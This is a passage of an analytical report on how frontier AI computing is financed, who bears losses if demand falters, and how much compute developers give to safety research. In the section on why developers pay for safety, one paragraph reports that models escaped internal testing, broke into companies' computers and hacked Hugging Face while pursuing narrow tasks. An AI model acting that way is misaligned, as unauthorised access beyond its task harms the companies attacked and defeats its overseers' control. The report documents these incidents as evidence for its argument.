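Anthropic is also trying to depend less on cloud companies because Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop competing AI models. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners provide the land and power and run the data centre day to day, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). Because Anthropic leases the equipment, someone else has to buy the chips.

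In a $63 billion deal announced on 26 October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom produces Google's specialised processors. The financiers depend mainly on Anthropic's rent and on the chips' resale value if Anthropic stops paying.

Neither Anthropic's credit nor the resale value of Google's chips is especially safe. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to the newsletter thezvi, and Google's chips have fewer potential users than Nvidia's. This is why Broadcom's promise to support the resale value matters so much to the deal. That promise could cost Broadcom up to about $43 billion, UA.News reports.

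Broadcom has also taken on a second risk. Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can cover some of its quarterly lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. This lets Anthropic keep paying rent when it is short of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses revenue targets, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes at 85% of the market price, receiving $100 worth of shares for every $85 of debt.

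Broadcom accepts these risks because it wants to sell chips. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks such support is necessary to compete with Nvidia, which also helps some large buyers with financing. A supplier is therefore providing the kind of guarantee that a government might otherwise have to offer. Probably no supplier has a comparable reason to guarantee a test laboratory, because a laboratory orders very little equipment by comparison.

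### Renting a rival's clusters

SpaceX's contract with Anthropic is much looser. The original deal covered all of the Colossus 1 site in Memphis, with chips equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. It would cost $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025. Later agreements raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which Tom's Hardware expected in December 2026.

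The headline figure greatly overstates the commitment. Anthropic cannot leave during initial periods that end in January and March 2027. After that, the 90-day exit clause applies, and SpaceX can be sure of only about $9 billion at any time.

SpaceX opened Colossus 1 in 2024 to train its own models, almost two years before Anthropic agreed to rent it. SpaceX could build without an outside customer because it had a use for the cluster and could expect to find a tenant later. Anthropic gets capacity quickly and can give it up if demand falls, although Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

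The loosest contract thus covers Nvidia chips, which many companies can use, while the leases for Google's more specialised chips bind Anthropic firmly and come with Broadcom's support. The theory of hold-up would predict this, since the owner of specialised equipment has more to lose if its customer leaves. But Anthropic can cancel its contracts with Microsoft and Nscale only in limited circumstances, even though they also cover Nvidia chips. Those suppliers may want firm promises because they are still building.

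### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI, like Anthropic, rents most of its computing power. Its data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

OpenAI has filed for a share listing only confidentially, so it has not published a total directly comparable with Anthropic's $900.9 billion, but its plans are of a similar order. Internally, it forecasts capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its suppliers would need to add about 10 in two years, which would cost around $440 billion at the typical construction cost given earlier. OpenAI expects to share the cost of Stargate, its $500 billion infrastructure plan, with the investor SoftBank,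 the cloud company Oracle and MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi. Because of MGX, not all of this money is private, but MGX is investing in the hope of a return, not buying safety research or testing as a government might.

Google owns most of its computing power and for years could pay for it with cash from its business, but it no longer can. Its parent company, Alphabet (2026), spent about $31 billion on capital projects in 2022 and told investors in June 2026 that it would fund much higher spending with operating cash, debt and new shares. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $51.4 billion on capital projects, while its operations brought in $42.3 billion, according to International Business Times UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown* (2026). A $5.2 billion payment for a European fine accounts for only part of the gap. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion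 from bonds and $12.4 billion from shares that quarter.

Alphabet ended the quarter with $265.1 billion in cash and securities, so it can build without a commitment from any single customer. Anthropic's commitments to Google total about $121 billion over roughly seven years. The yearly average is less than a tenth of the $195 billion to $205 billion that Alphabet planned to invest in 2026. Google can also use new chips for its own models, search and advertising, or rent them to cloud customers. Alphabet is therefore the clearest case of a company building ahead of demand at its own risk.

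Other large technology companies face similar financial pressure. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that across Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%. On those trends, their combined capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow from around the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's trend for Alphabet reached that point in early 2027, but Alphabet's free cash flow had already turned negative in the second quarter of 2026. All five were profitable when Epoch AI made its estimate, so they can still borrow, but their building plans now depend more on what lenders and shareholders think of AI.

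### How fast capacity is growing

The money has already paid for working machines. According to Epoch AI, the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold. The record size for a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened.

Governments once owned many of the leading supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that Britain, Germany and Japan were long among the main supercomputing powers but now play marginal roles in AI supercomputing. It links the change to the dominance of large American companies. None of Anthropic's named suppliers is a government body, and the guarantee behind its leased chips comes from Broadcom.

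Clusters may become harder to redeploy as the largest developers grow. At the end of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI together used only about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power, so a supplier that lost one of them could look for tenants in a much larger market. Epoch AI calculates that if their share started at 20% and their computing power grew a third faster than the world's, they would use about 80% of it within five years, leaving a supplier that lost either company with few other potential tenants. Building a general-purpose cluster is low-risk today partly because other customers could rent it, but those customers may be a small minority of the market by the time many of these contracts end.

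### Customers or research?

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates from the prospectus that serving paying customers took $2.38 billion, or 27%, and that free access to Claude took at most $0.64 billion. At least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. A year earlier, serving customers had taken up to 44% of a much smaller total.

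Google's figures are harder to interpret because they do not separate research from serving customers. About half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside companies and business users of its Gemini models. Google DeepMind shares the rest with services such as recommendation systems.

Anthropic put most of its computing into research and other internal work even though it did not have enough to meet customer demand, so it gave up some immediate sales to develop future models. In the first half of 2026, it earned almost $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing to serve paying customers, though an extra dollar would probably have earned less than this average.

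A developer will therefore forgo revenue for research, at least when it expects the research to produce better products. But Anthropic's 66% combines training more capable models, testing their safety and its engineers' everyday use of Claude. Anthropic's commitments are strong evidence that private companies will pay for general computing capacity when they expect it to earn revenue, but they don't show how much of that capacity safety researchers will get to use.

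## Who loses if the demand does not come?

Developers have promised to pay for training clusters partly out of revenue they do not yet have. If that revenue falls short, the contracts determine how the loss is divided among developers, cloud companies, lenders, power utilities and households. Most of the evidence is about training clusters and their power supply, because most of the money has gone there.

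### From the developer to its lenders

If Anthropic's sales stop growing in 2028, its shareholders lose first, because its take-or-pay contracts with Amazon and Google oblige it to pay for machines even if they stand idle. Anthropic could end its contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, and SpaceX would then have to find another tenant or use the chips itself. Anthropic could also borrow. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026), it has a $15 billion credit line from banks and an option to raise another $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google through convertible notes.

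Some of that credit might not be available in a crisis. Anthropic warns that certain defaults could make much of its lease obligations due at once and limit its use of Broadcom's $42 billion of notes to pay them, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*.

A cloud company loses little as long as the developer can pay. If the developer cannot, the cloud company may still owe rent to its own landlords. Fortune (2026) reports that five large technology companies had promised $969 billion in future lease payments at the end of 2025. Leases that had not yet begun, which accounting rules keep off the balance sheet, made up $662 billion of this. The ratings agency Moody's calculated that the $662 billion equals 113% of the five companies' adjusted debt. The companies also rent data centres for their own services, so only part of the sum depends on developers.

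When Anthropic leases chips directly, the loss passes to a company that exists only to own them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such company, AI XPV Platform, which is borrowing up to $34.5 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Senior lenders provide $30 billion, and Broadcom promises to cover most of their losses. Junior lenders provide $4.5 billion without that promise and are repaid only after the senior lenders. If Anthropic stopped paying with the whole debt outstanding, and the equipment sold for $15 billion, the senior lenders would take that $15 billion, Broadcom would pay them another $15 billion, and the junior lenders would lose everything. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the company borrows in about 16 stages and repays the debt from Anthropic's rent.

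Junior lenders earn 8.5% interest for taking this risk, compared with 5.75% on most of the senior debt. Some prospective lenders declined to lend because Anthropic had not shown them its detailed finances, according to Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*.

The buildings have separate lenders. Project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and supply to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the loss. At one site, Lake Mariner, Google can take over the lease or make a payment towards the debt. Google's promise covers each building only once that building's lease begins, so until then the lenders depend on the site's developer, TeraWulf, to finish construction. Fluidstack's lease there lasts ten years, twice as long as Anthropic's lease on the chips,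 so the buildings will probably need a second generation of chips to earn rent for the full term.

Broadcom and Google would therefore bear many of these losses. Broadcom's guarantees could cost it up to $29 billion on the $34.5 billion deal and up to $43 billion on the later $63 billion deal. The total of $72 billion is more than 60% of the AI chip revenue that Broadcom projects for its 2027 financial year, when it expects Anthropic to be its largest computing customer. Broadcom could lose sales and have to pay its guarantees at the same time. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School, cited by UA.News, notes that supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

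### How long do AI chips earn their keep?

The size of the loss depends on how long the chips can earn money. As a simple rule, each year's revenue must cover the cost of the asset divided by its life in years, plus running costs and the return investors require. For a $10 billion cluster with running costs of $1 billion a year and a required return of 10%, revenue must reach $4 billion a year if the chips last five years ($2 billion for the asset, $1 billion for running costs and $1 billion for investors). If the chips last only three years, the yearly cost of the asset rises to $3.3 billion and the total to about $5.3 billion.

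The rule slightly overstates the revenue needed, because it applies the 10% return to the full $10 billion every year, even after the owner has recovered some of it. Applying the return only to the unrecovered part gives about $3.6 billion a year for a five-year life and $5 billion a year for a three-year life. Either way, the cluster with the shorter life needs a third more revenue each year, or slightly more than that.

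The table applies the simple rule to assets that differ only in how long they last. The 30-year asset could be a power plant.

| Life of the $10 billion asset | Revenue needed each year | Cost still unrecovered if demand ends after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $5.3 billion | None |
| 5 years | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 30 years | $2.3 billion | $9.0 billion |

A chip owner has to recover the cost of the chips quickly, and soon knows whether that has happened. A power plant owner needs much less revenue each year but needs customers for decades. If AI demand disappeared after three years, the plant owner would have more to lose than the chip owner, unless someone else wanted the electricity.

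The best indication of chip life in 2026 comes from leases. Anthropic's lease from AI XPV Platform runs for five years, as do its $125.2 billion of lease commitments for Google's chips. xAI, now owned by SpaceX, opened the Colossus 1 data center in 2024. Anthropic has agreed to rent it until 2029, so its Nvidia chips could still be earning rent after about five years if neither side leaves early. But a lease mainly determines who pays if the chips become obsolete. If Google's chips stop being competitive after three years, Anthropic will still owe rent for another two. Five years is a reasonable planning assumption, but chips under these leases could become obsolete after three.

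How long chips stay in use also depends on demand. Once the $10 billion cluster is built, it is worth running as long as it earns more than its $1 billion running cost. During a shortage, customers will pay enough to keep old chips running. In a slump, newer and more efficient chips also become cheap, and owners may have to shut down the old ones early. Resale prices would then be low just when lenders needed to sell, so Broadcom's support matters most if the whole market falls.

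### The power utility and its other customers

A utility may build power lines and substations for a data centre and expect to recover the cost over decades. Suppose it spends $600 million and plans to recover $20 million a year for 30 years. If the data centre closes after five years, the utility will still have $500 million to recover. If regulators let it charge this equally to a million other customers, each will pay $500.

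Utility tariffs, the published prices and terms of service, can prevent this. A minimum charge works like take-or-pay, since the data centre pays for a set share of the power it reserved even if it uses less. An exit fee covers costs still unrecovered when a customer leaves early, which would be $500 million in the example. Neither helps much if the customer is bankrupt, so a utility may also require a deposit or a guarantee from a financially stronger company.

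On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for very large customers within 60 days. FERC told them to address five subjects, including how to stop the costs of serving such customers from shifting to others. Its order to the Midwestern operator, MISO, calls for a standard contract under which large customers would bear the costs and risks of the network upgrades they need, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs Midcontinent Independent System Operator To Revise Tariff* (2026).

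Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that the orders did not change any tariff. All six operators have since proposed new rules, which Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares. The proposals use similar tools, including upfront deposits and cost recovery contracts, but differ by region, especially on costs and on whether a project must bring its own power supply. Interested parties could still comment on them in December. States keep control of the terms on which utilities sell power to final customers, according to National Law Review's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration*, so whether a household is protected will depend partly on where it is.

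Power plants are a bigger problem than connections, because they serve everyone and it is harder to say who caused the need for them. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds capacity auctions to pay power suppliers to be available in a future year. Its July 2026 auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of its requirement, which PJM blames largely on data centres. To fill the gap, PJM wants to sign commitments of up to 15 years with new suppliers, at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt per day, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*. At that price, filling the whole gap would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or nearly $21 billion over 15 years. If the data centres closed or never opened, PJM's remaining customers might have to keep paying for the plants.

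FERC approved much of this plan in September 2026 but suspended it for five months, partly because PJM had not shown that it would divide the costs fairly. PJM also wanted to require collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, or about $10 billion in all, from the companies that buy power for customers, but FERC doubted that PJM had justified the figure. *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy, citing a voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, then urged PJM to make large users pay for the generation they require.

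Households are already paying for data centres that do not yet exist. PJM's independent market monitor attributed 40% of the costs in the December 2025 auction to data centres due to open in 2027 and 2028, according to *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026). The July 2026 auction attracted only about 525 megawatts of new supply, although high prices should encourage companies to build power plants. *AI for AI* models an investor that does not know how many data centres will open and whose new plants lower the price its existing plants earn. Such an investor may stop building while demand is still growing. A 15-year commitment encourages the investor to build by moving the risk of low demand to electricity customers.

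*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites a study for Virginia's legislature that found data centres were paying the full cost of serving them. The study still estimated that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's generation and transmission costs. That estimate assumes the demand comes. If it didn't come after the utility had built new plants and lines, market prices for power might fall, but households could still owe money for the construction.

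Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres and to cover price increases that its demand causes where new generation is unavailable. But it is still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centres, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The company might also be unable to honour its pledge in a slump.

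### Are developers building too much?

The evidence for a shortage of computing capacity is strong. Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Anthropic was still short of capacity in the third quarter, when its revenue grew another 45%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi considers that growth slow by the company's earlier standards.

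OpenAI's recent figures are weaker. Its annualized revenue passed $25 billion by February 2026 and was about $50 billion at the end of November. The Wall Street Journal reported that revenue had barely changed in two months, but OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two months is a short time, and customers may have moved to competitors rather than stopped buying AI. If so, OpenAI's suppliers could rent its unused chips to those competitors, and the loss would be much smaller than in a slump that affected everyone.

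An opinion piece in Observer argues that Anthropic's commitments depend on businesses adopting AI on the company's schedule, while many of the businesses the author advises still use it for basic tasks that older models can handle. Cheaper models could also take some of the work. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, conclude that there are bubbles in only parts of the industry. They see substantial support from actual revenue at the large listed infrastructure companies, and more signs of a bubble in speculative data-centre projects and highly valued private developers.

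The telecommunications boom of the 1990s shows that investors can be right about a technology and still lose their money. Marciniak recounts that annual capital spending by listed US telecommunications companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. WorldCom and Global Crossing failed, but internet traffic kept growing and later companies used the fibre. AI chips will become obsolete sooner than fibre did, so they will be less useful if demand comes late. But profitable companies are paying for much of today's construction, whereas many of the telecommunications companies were deeply in debt.

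The shortage makes it unlikely that developers had overbuilt by late 2026. It is much weaker evidence about 2029 or 2030, when Anthropic will owe far more than it does now and customers will be able to choose from several more generations of chips and models.

### OpenAI and the federal backstop

Taxpayers could also take on some of the losses. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, asking for several kinds of support, each for different assets (Lehane, 2025).

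| Support | Assets |
|---|---|
| A wider tax credit for advanced manufacturing | The chip supply chain, grid components such as transformers and the steel for them, AI server production, and AI data centres |
| Grants, cost-sharing, loans or loan guarantees | US manufacturing, especially of copper, aluminium, electrical steel, rare earths and materials for chips |
| Direct funding | Grid components, including transformers, switchgear and cables |
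| Federal loans and grants | Electricity transmission lines |
| A national reserve | Copper, aluminium, rare earths and raw semiconductor materials |

OpenAI thus wanted a tax credit for data centres but did not ask for loan guarantees for them. The credit was worth 35%, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). If the whole $10 billion cluster in the earlier example qualified, its owner would have to recover only $6.5 billion, and the revenue needed over a five-year life would fall from $4 billion to about $3 billion a year. The government would bear this cost whether or not demand came, whereas a loan guarantee costs it money mainly if the borrower defaults.

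Lehane made two other requests that were more closely related to safety-relevant capacity. He asked the government to give CAISI enough staff and technical resources, but did not name a sum. He also proposed a "Classified Stargate", in which private investors and government partners would set up secure data centres for government AI, without specifying who would bear the risk.

On 5 November OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, went further at a Wall Street Journal conference and suggested that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). This would make borrowing cheaper and let companies borrow a larger share of the cost. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop, Friar replied, "Exactly," according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI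 retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) adds that Friar linked the need for support to uncertainty about how long AI data centres will last, which also makes payback hard to calculate.

Friar withdrew the suggestion that evening, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had "muddied the point". The next day David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI". A few hours later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. "If we get it wrong, that's on us," he added, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025). 3DTested reports that Altman said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for semiconductor manufacturing.

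Senator Elizabeth Warren was not satisfied, and on 18 November she wrote to Sacks and Kratsios to ask what aid they planned for AI companies, whether they had discussed a backstop with them, and whether they had prepared one, explicit or implicit (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She also wrote that OpenAI had requested loan guarantees or grants that could prop up its commercial data centres. Her description goes further than Lehane's text, which requested such support for manufacturers and their materials, although cheaper equipment would have helped data centres indirectly. Her broader concern was that OpenAI might become so entangled with the economy that the government would have to rescue it, which could happen without any formal guarantee.

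Private companies have since provided much of what Friar wanted from the government. Broadcom, for example, backstops AI XPV Platform's $24 billion of senior debt, which has an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than the junior debt. That difference would be worth $660 million a year, which Epoch AI notes is an upper limit on the value of the backstop, because senior lenders also get paid first. The refusal of a federal backstop therefore did not stop the construction of training clusters, but a test laboratory would probably have no supplier like Broadcom to turn to.

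### What would a slump do to safety work?

Frontier developers have not yet been through a long fall in demand, so what follows is conjecture. A developer short of cash could not easily cut its take-or-pay bills, but it could lay off staff and end contracts with outside testers. Safety teams might be especially vulnerable if managers thought other teams could bring in revenue sooner. Thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, though a document written to attract investors may not predict what managers would do.

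The same developer would have idle chips that it still had to pay for. It could give them to safety researchers at little extra cost, and could do so quickly because Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool. It could also use them to train a better model and try to win back customers. Its managers would decide, since none of the computing contracts described here reserves capacity for safety.

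Researchers outside the companies might gain more. The owner of the $10 billion cluster needs $4 billion a year to justify building it but only a little over $1 billion to keep it running, so rents could fall by almost three-quarters before the owner switched it off. Marciniak cites research on how unequal access to computing may reduce independent scrutiny of influential AI systems, and cheap chips would make access less unequal. But chips would become cheap only if demand fell across the industry, because if a single developer failed, its competitors would probably take most of its capacity.

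Cheap chips would also do little for evaluation infrastructure, which depends more on skilled teams than on hardware. Independent testers could lose their customers in the same slump and have to lay off staff. A government that hoped to buy chips at low prices would need researchers ready to use them, and would have only a few years before the hardware became obsolete.

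## How much capacity do developers give to safety unprompted?

A developer's managers decide how much of its computing power safety researchers may use, in both good and bad years. The useful evidence is therefore how developers divide their chips, and how many people they assign to safety, when no government pays them to.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, created to find ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to this. OpenAI reassessed its computing budgets every quarter, and executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. daily.dev's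 *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1% to 2%.

OpenAI's promise was worded so loosely that it is hard to say whether the company had broken it by then. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under that last plan, a first-year share of 1% or 2% would have been on schedule.

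The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was roughly the 0.2 gigawatts it had at the end of that year, the full 20% would have been 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 1.9 gigawatts it had at the end of 2025. Both figures would be higher if "secured" included capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Goldman (2024) reports that OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left, and folded its work into wider research. Altman and Brockman responded with a plan that put more weight on testing models under development, the safety work closest to OpenAI's products, and less on theoretical ways to make future models safe.

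Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to their claims, but Leike's public posts support their account. The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Most said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days, but one said it had existed from the start. They also said that Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to get it chips. The public promise evidently gave the researchers little leverage after they lost his support.

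### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic published a much better figure on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development during one week, 13 to 20 July. Safety work included alignment (making models act as people intend), interpretability (finding out how models reach their answers) and evaluation tests, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

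Some work makes a model both safer and more capable. Anthropic counted such work as capability work if it served both aims equally, so the company calls its estimate of safety work conservative, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Reuters reported it as safety's share of the computing used for research that AI carried out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reported it as AI-driven research's share of all research computing. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, in Bloomberg, reported that 6% to 12% of computing went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

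Reuters is probably right. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* interprets the figure the same way and reports that Anthropic called both percentages conservative. Counting dual-purpose work as capability work would lower a safety share but not change the share of research that AI performs. If 12% is a safety share, AI-driven research used at most half of Anthropic's research computing, since otherwise safety would have taken more than 6% of the total. Safety would also have used less than 6% of the computing for the remaining research.

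Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and its own use of its models in the first half of 2026. If the 6% share from one week in July held throughout, safety research used about $360 million of computing in those six months, or 4% of everything the company spent on computing. That rate comes to about $700 million a year, several times UK AISI's annual budget of £66 million. This is a rough estimate, because the $5.93 billion includes engineers' everyday use of Claude, which may not count as research, and because one week may not represent half a year.

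### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the problem of counting

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a comparable share. OpenAI has given a figure for monitoring, which Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. That overhead is about one-sixth of the total compute once monitoring is included. It isn't comparable to Anthropic's 6%, because it measures the monitoring of models while they work, whereas Anthropic's figure measures research into making models safe. OpenAI could do a lot of monitoring and little safety research, or the reverse.

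Publications are a poor measure of how much capacity developers give to safety, because they depend heavily on what each company chooses to publish and where. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers by title. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic. Readers soon pointed out that Finke had not included a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. Developers also keep most of their work on improving frontier models secret, while DeepMind publishes a great deal of ordinary science.

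Safety's share of computing, even if accurate, is a poor measure of effort. A researcher who spends a month reading a model's answers may use very little computing, while a single training run can occupy a whole cluster. The share also changes when other research grows or shrinks. If safety uses 6 units of computing and other research uses 94, doubling the other research cuts safety's share from 6% to about 3%, even though safety still uses 6 units. A constant share can also hide an increase in safety computing. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's research computing in 2025 at $4.1 billion, so a 6% share would have been worth about $250 million that year, compared with about $700 million at the 2026 rate.

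Developers could also exploit the vague boundary between safety and capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition for limiting how much computing developers devote to improving their models. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research escape the limit, because they expect companies to relabel their projects. A public contract that paid for "safety computing" would give developers the same incentive to relabel capability research as safety work.

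Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips, with its purpose and chip-hours, and publish the totals. They think robust auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If they mean six percentage points, the error could be as large as Anthropic's whole safety share. Such an audit could detect a large shift away from capability research, but it might miss a developer that halved its safety work.

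Staff numbers would be a useful second measure, but the available figures show only changes. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in 2026 and was moving more than 100 others in December, including senior team leaders. Many of the first group came from the teams that train and run its models. Anthropic could evidently enlarge its safety workforce quickly from its own staff, without a government contract, and could presumably move those employees back just as quickly.

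### Why developers pay for safety

Businesses will not give an AI agent access to their systems if they expect it to delete files or deceive them. Anthropic is especially dependent on their trust. According to The Indian Express, two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and many of its largest customers have no long-term contract. One frightening failure could cost it a large part of its income within months.

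Several such failures occurred in the summer of 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes how models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and broke into companies' computers. OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported three cases of unauthorised access on 30 July and had changed its security and alignment practices by the end of August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It blamed poor operational security and its models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both developers had good commercial reasons to act, because a developer whose model breaks into someone else's computer could face a lawsuit and bad publicity.

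Recruitment gives developers another reason to adopt responsible practices. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. Thezvi, who quotes this passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some recruits name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give competitors an exaggerated idea of its appeal.

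Investors may not object either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced that the company would postpone training its next model for the sake of security and alignment, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because other news may have moved the price of a newly listed and volatile share, but it does show that a short delay need not cause a sell-off.

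Developers sometimes do more for safety than seems profitable. Amodei lists Anthropic's costly choices of the past year in a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but delayed their general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Its bioweapons filters also block so many legitimate questions that competitors use this as a selling point. Thezvi accepts that these choices were expensive but thinks circumstances forced some of them. The choices mainly cost Anthropic sales, and a company that accepts lower sales may still be reluctant to give scarce chips to long-term research.

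### What competes with safety

Anthropic acknowledges in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on it are unclear, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. New models bring in customers, so the company needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. The draft did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research.

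Researchers at OpenAI have to ask senior executives for computing credits. Early in 2026, people close to the company said executives had often refused requests from researchers who did not work on language models, or granted too little to test their ideas (The Irish Times, *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, 2026). Altman had declared a "code red" in December 2025 over the need to improve ChatGPT after Google released a stronger model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied that the company was neglecting long-term research and said such research still received most of the computing power. The complaints came largely from people working on subjects such as video, so they are not direct evidence about safety. But they suggest that researchers still depended on senior executives for chips, as the Superalignment team had.

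Fear of losing ground to competitors also puts pressure on developers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. In 2026 the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. It then released the resulting model, Astra, although outside testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe. Competition did not prevent this expensive pause, but it may have limited how long OpenAI was willing to wait to find out whether Astra was safe.

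### The work that would happen anyway

If a piece of safety work makes a product more reliable, some developer will probably do it without outside money, though perhaps a few months later than with it. Outside funding therefore achieves more when it pays for work with little commercial value, such as methods for controlling much more capable future models, or technology that would let countries check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. Consistent with this, OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, which worked on distant problems, and promised more testing of the models it was about to sell.

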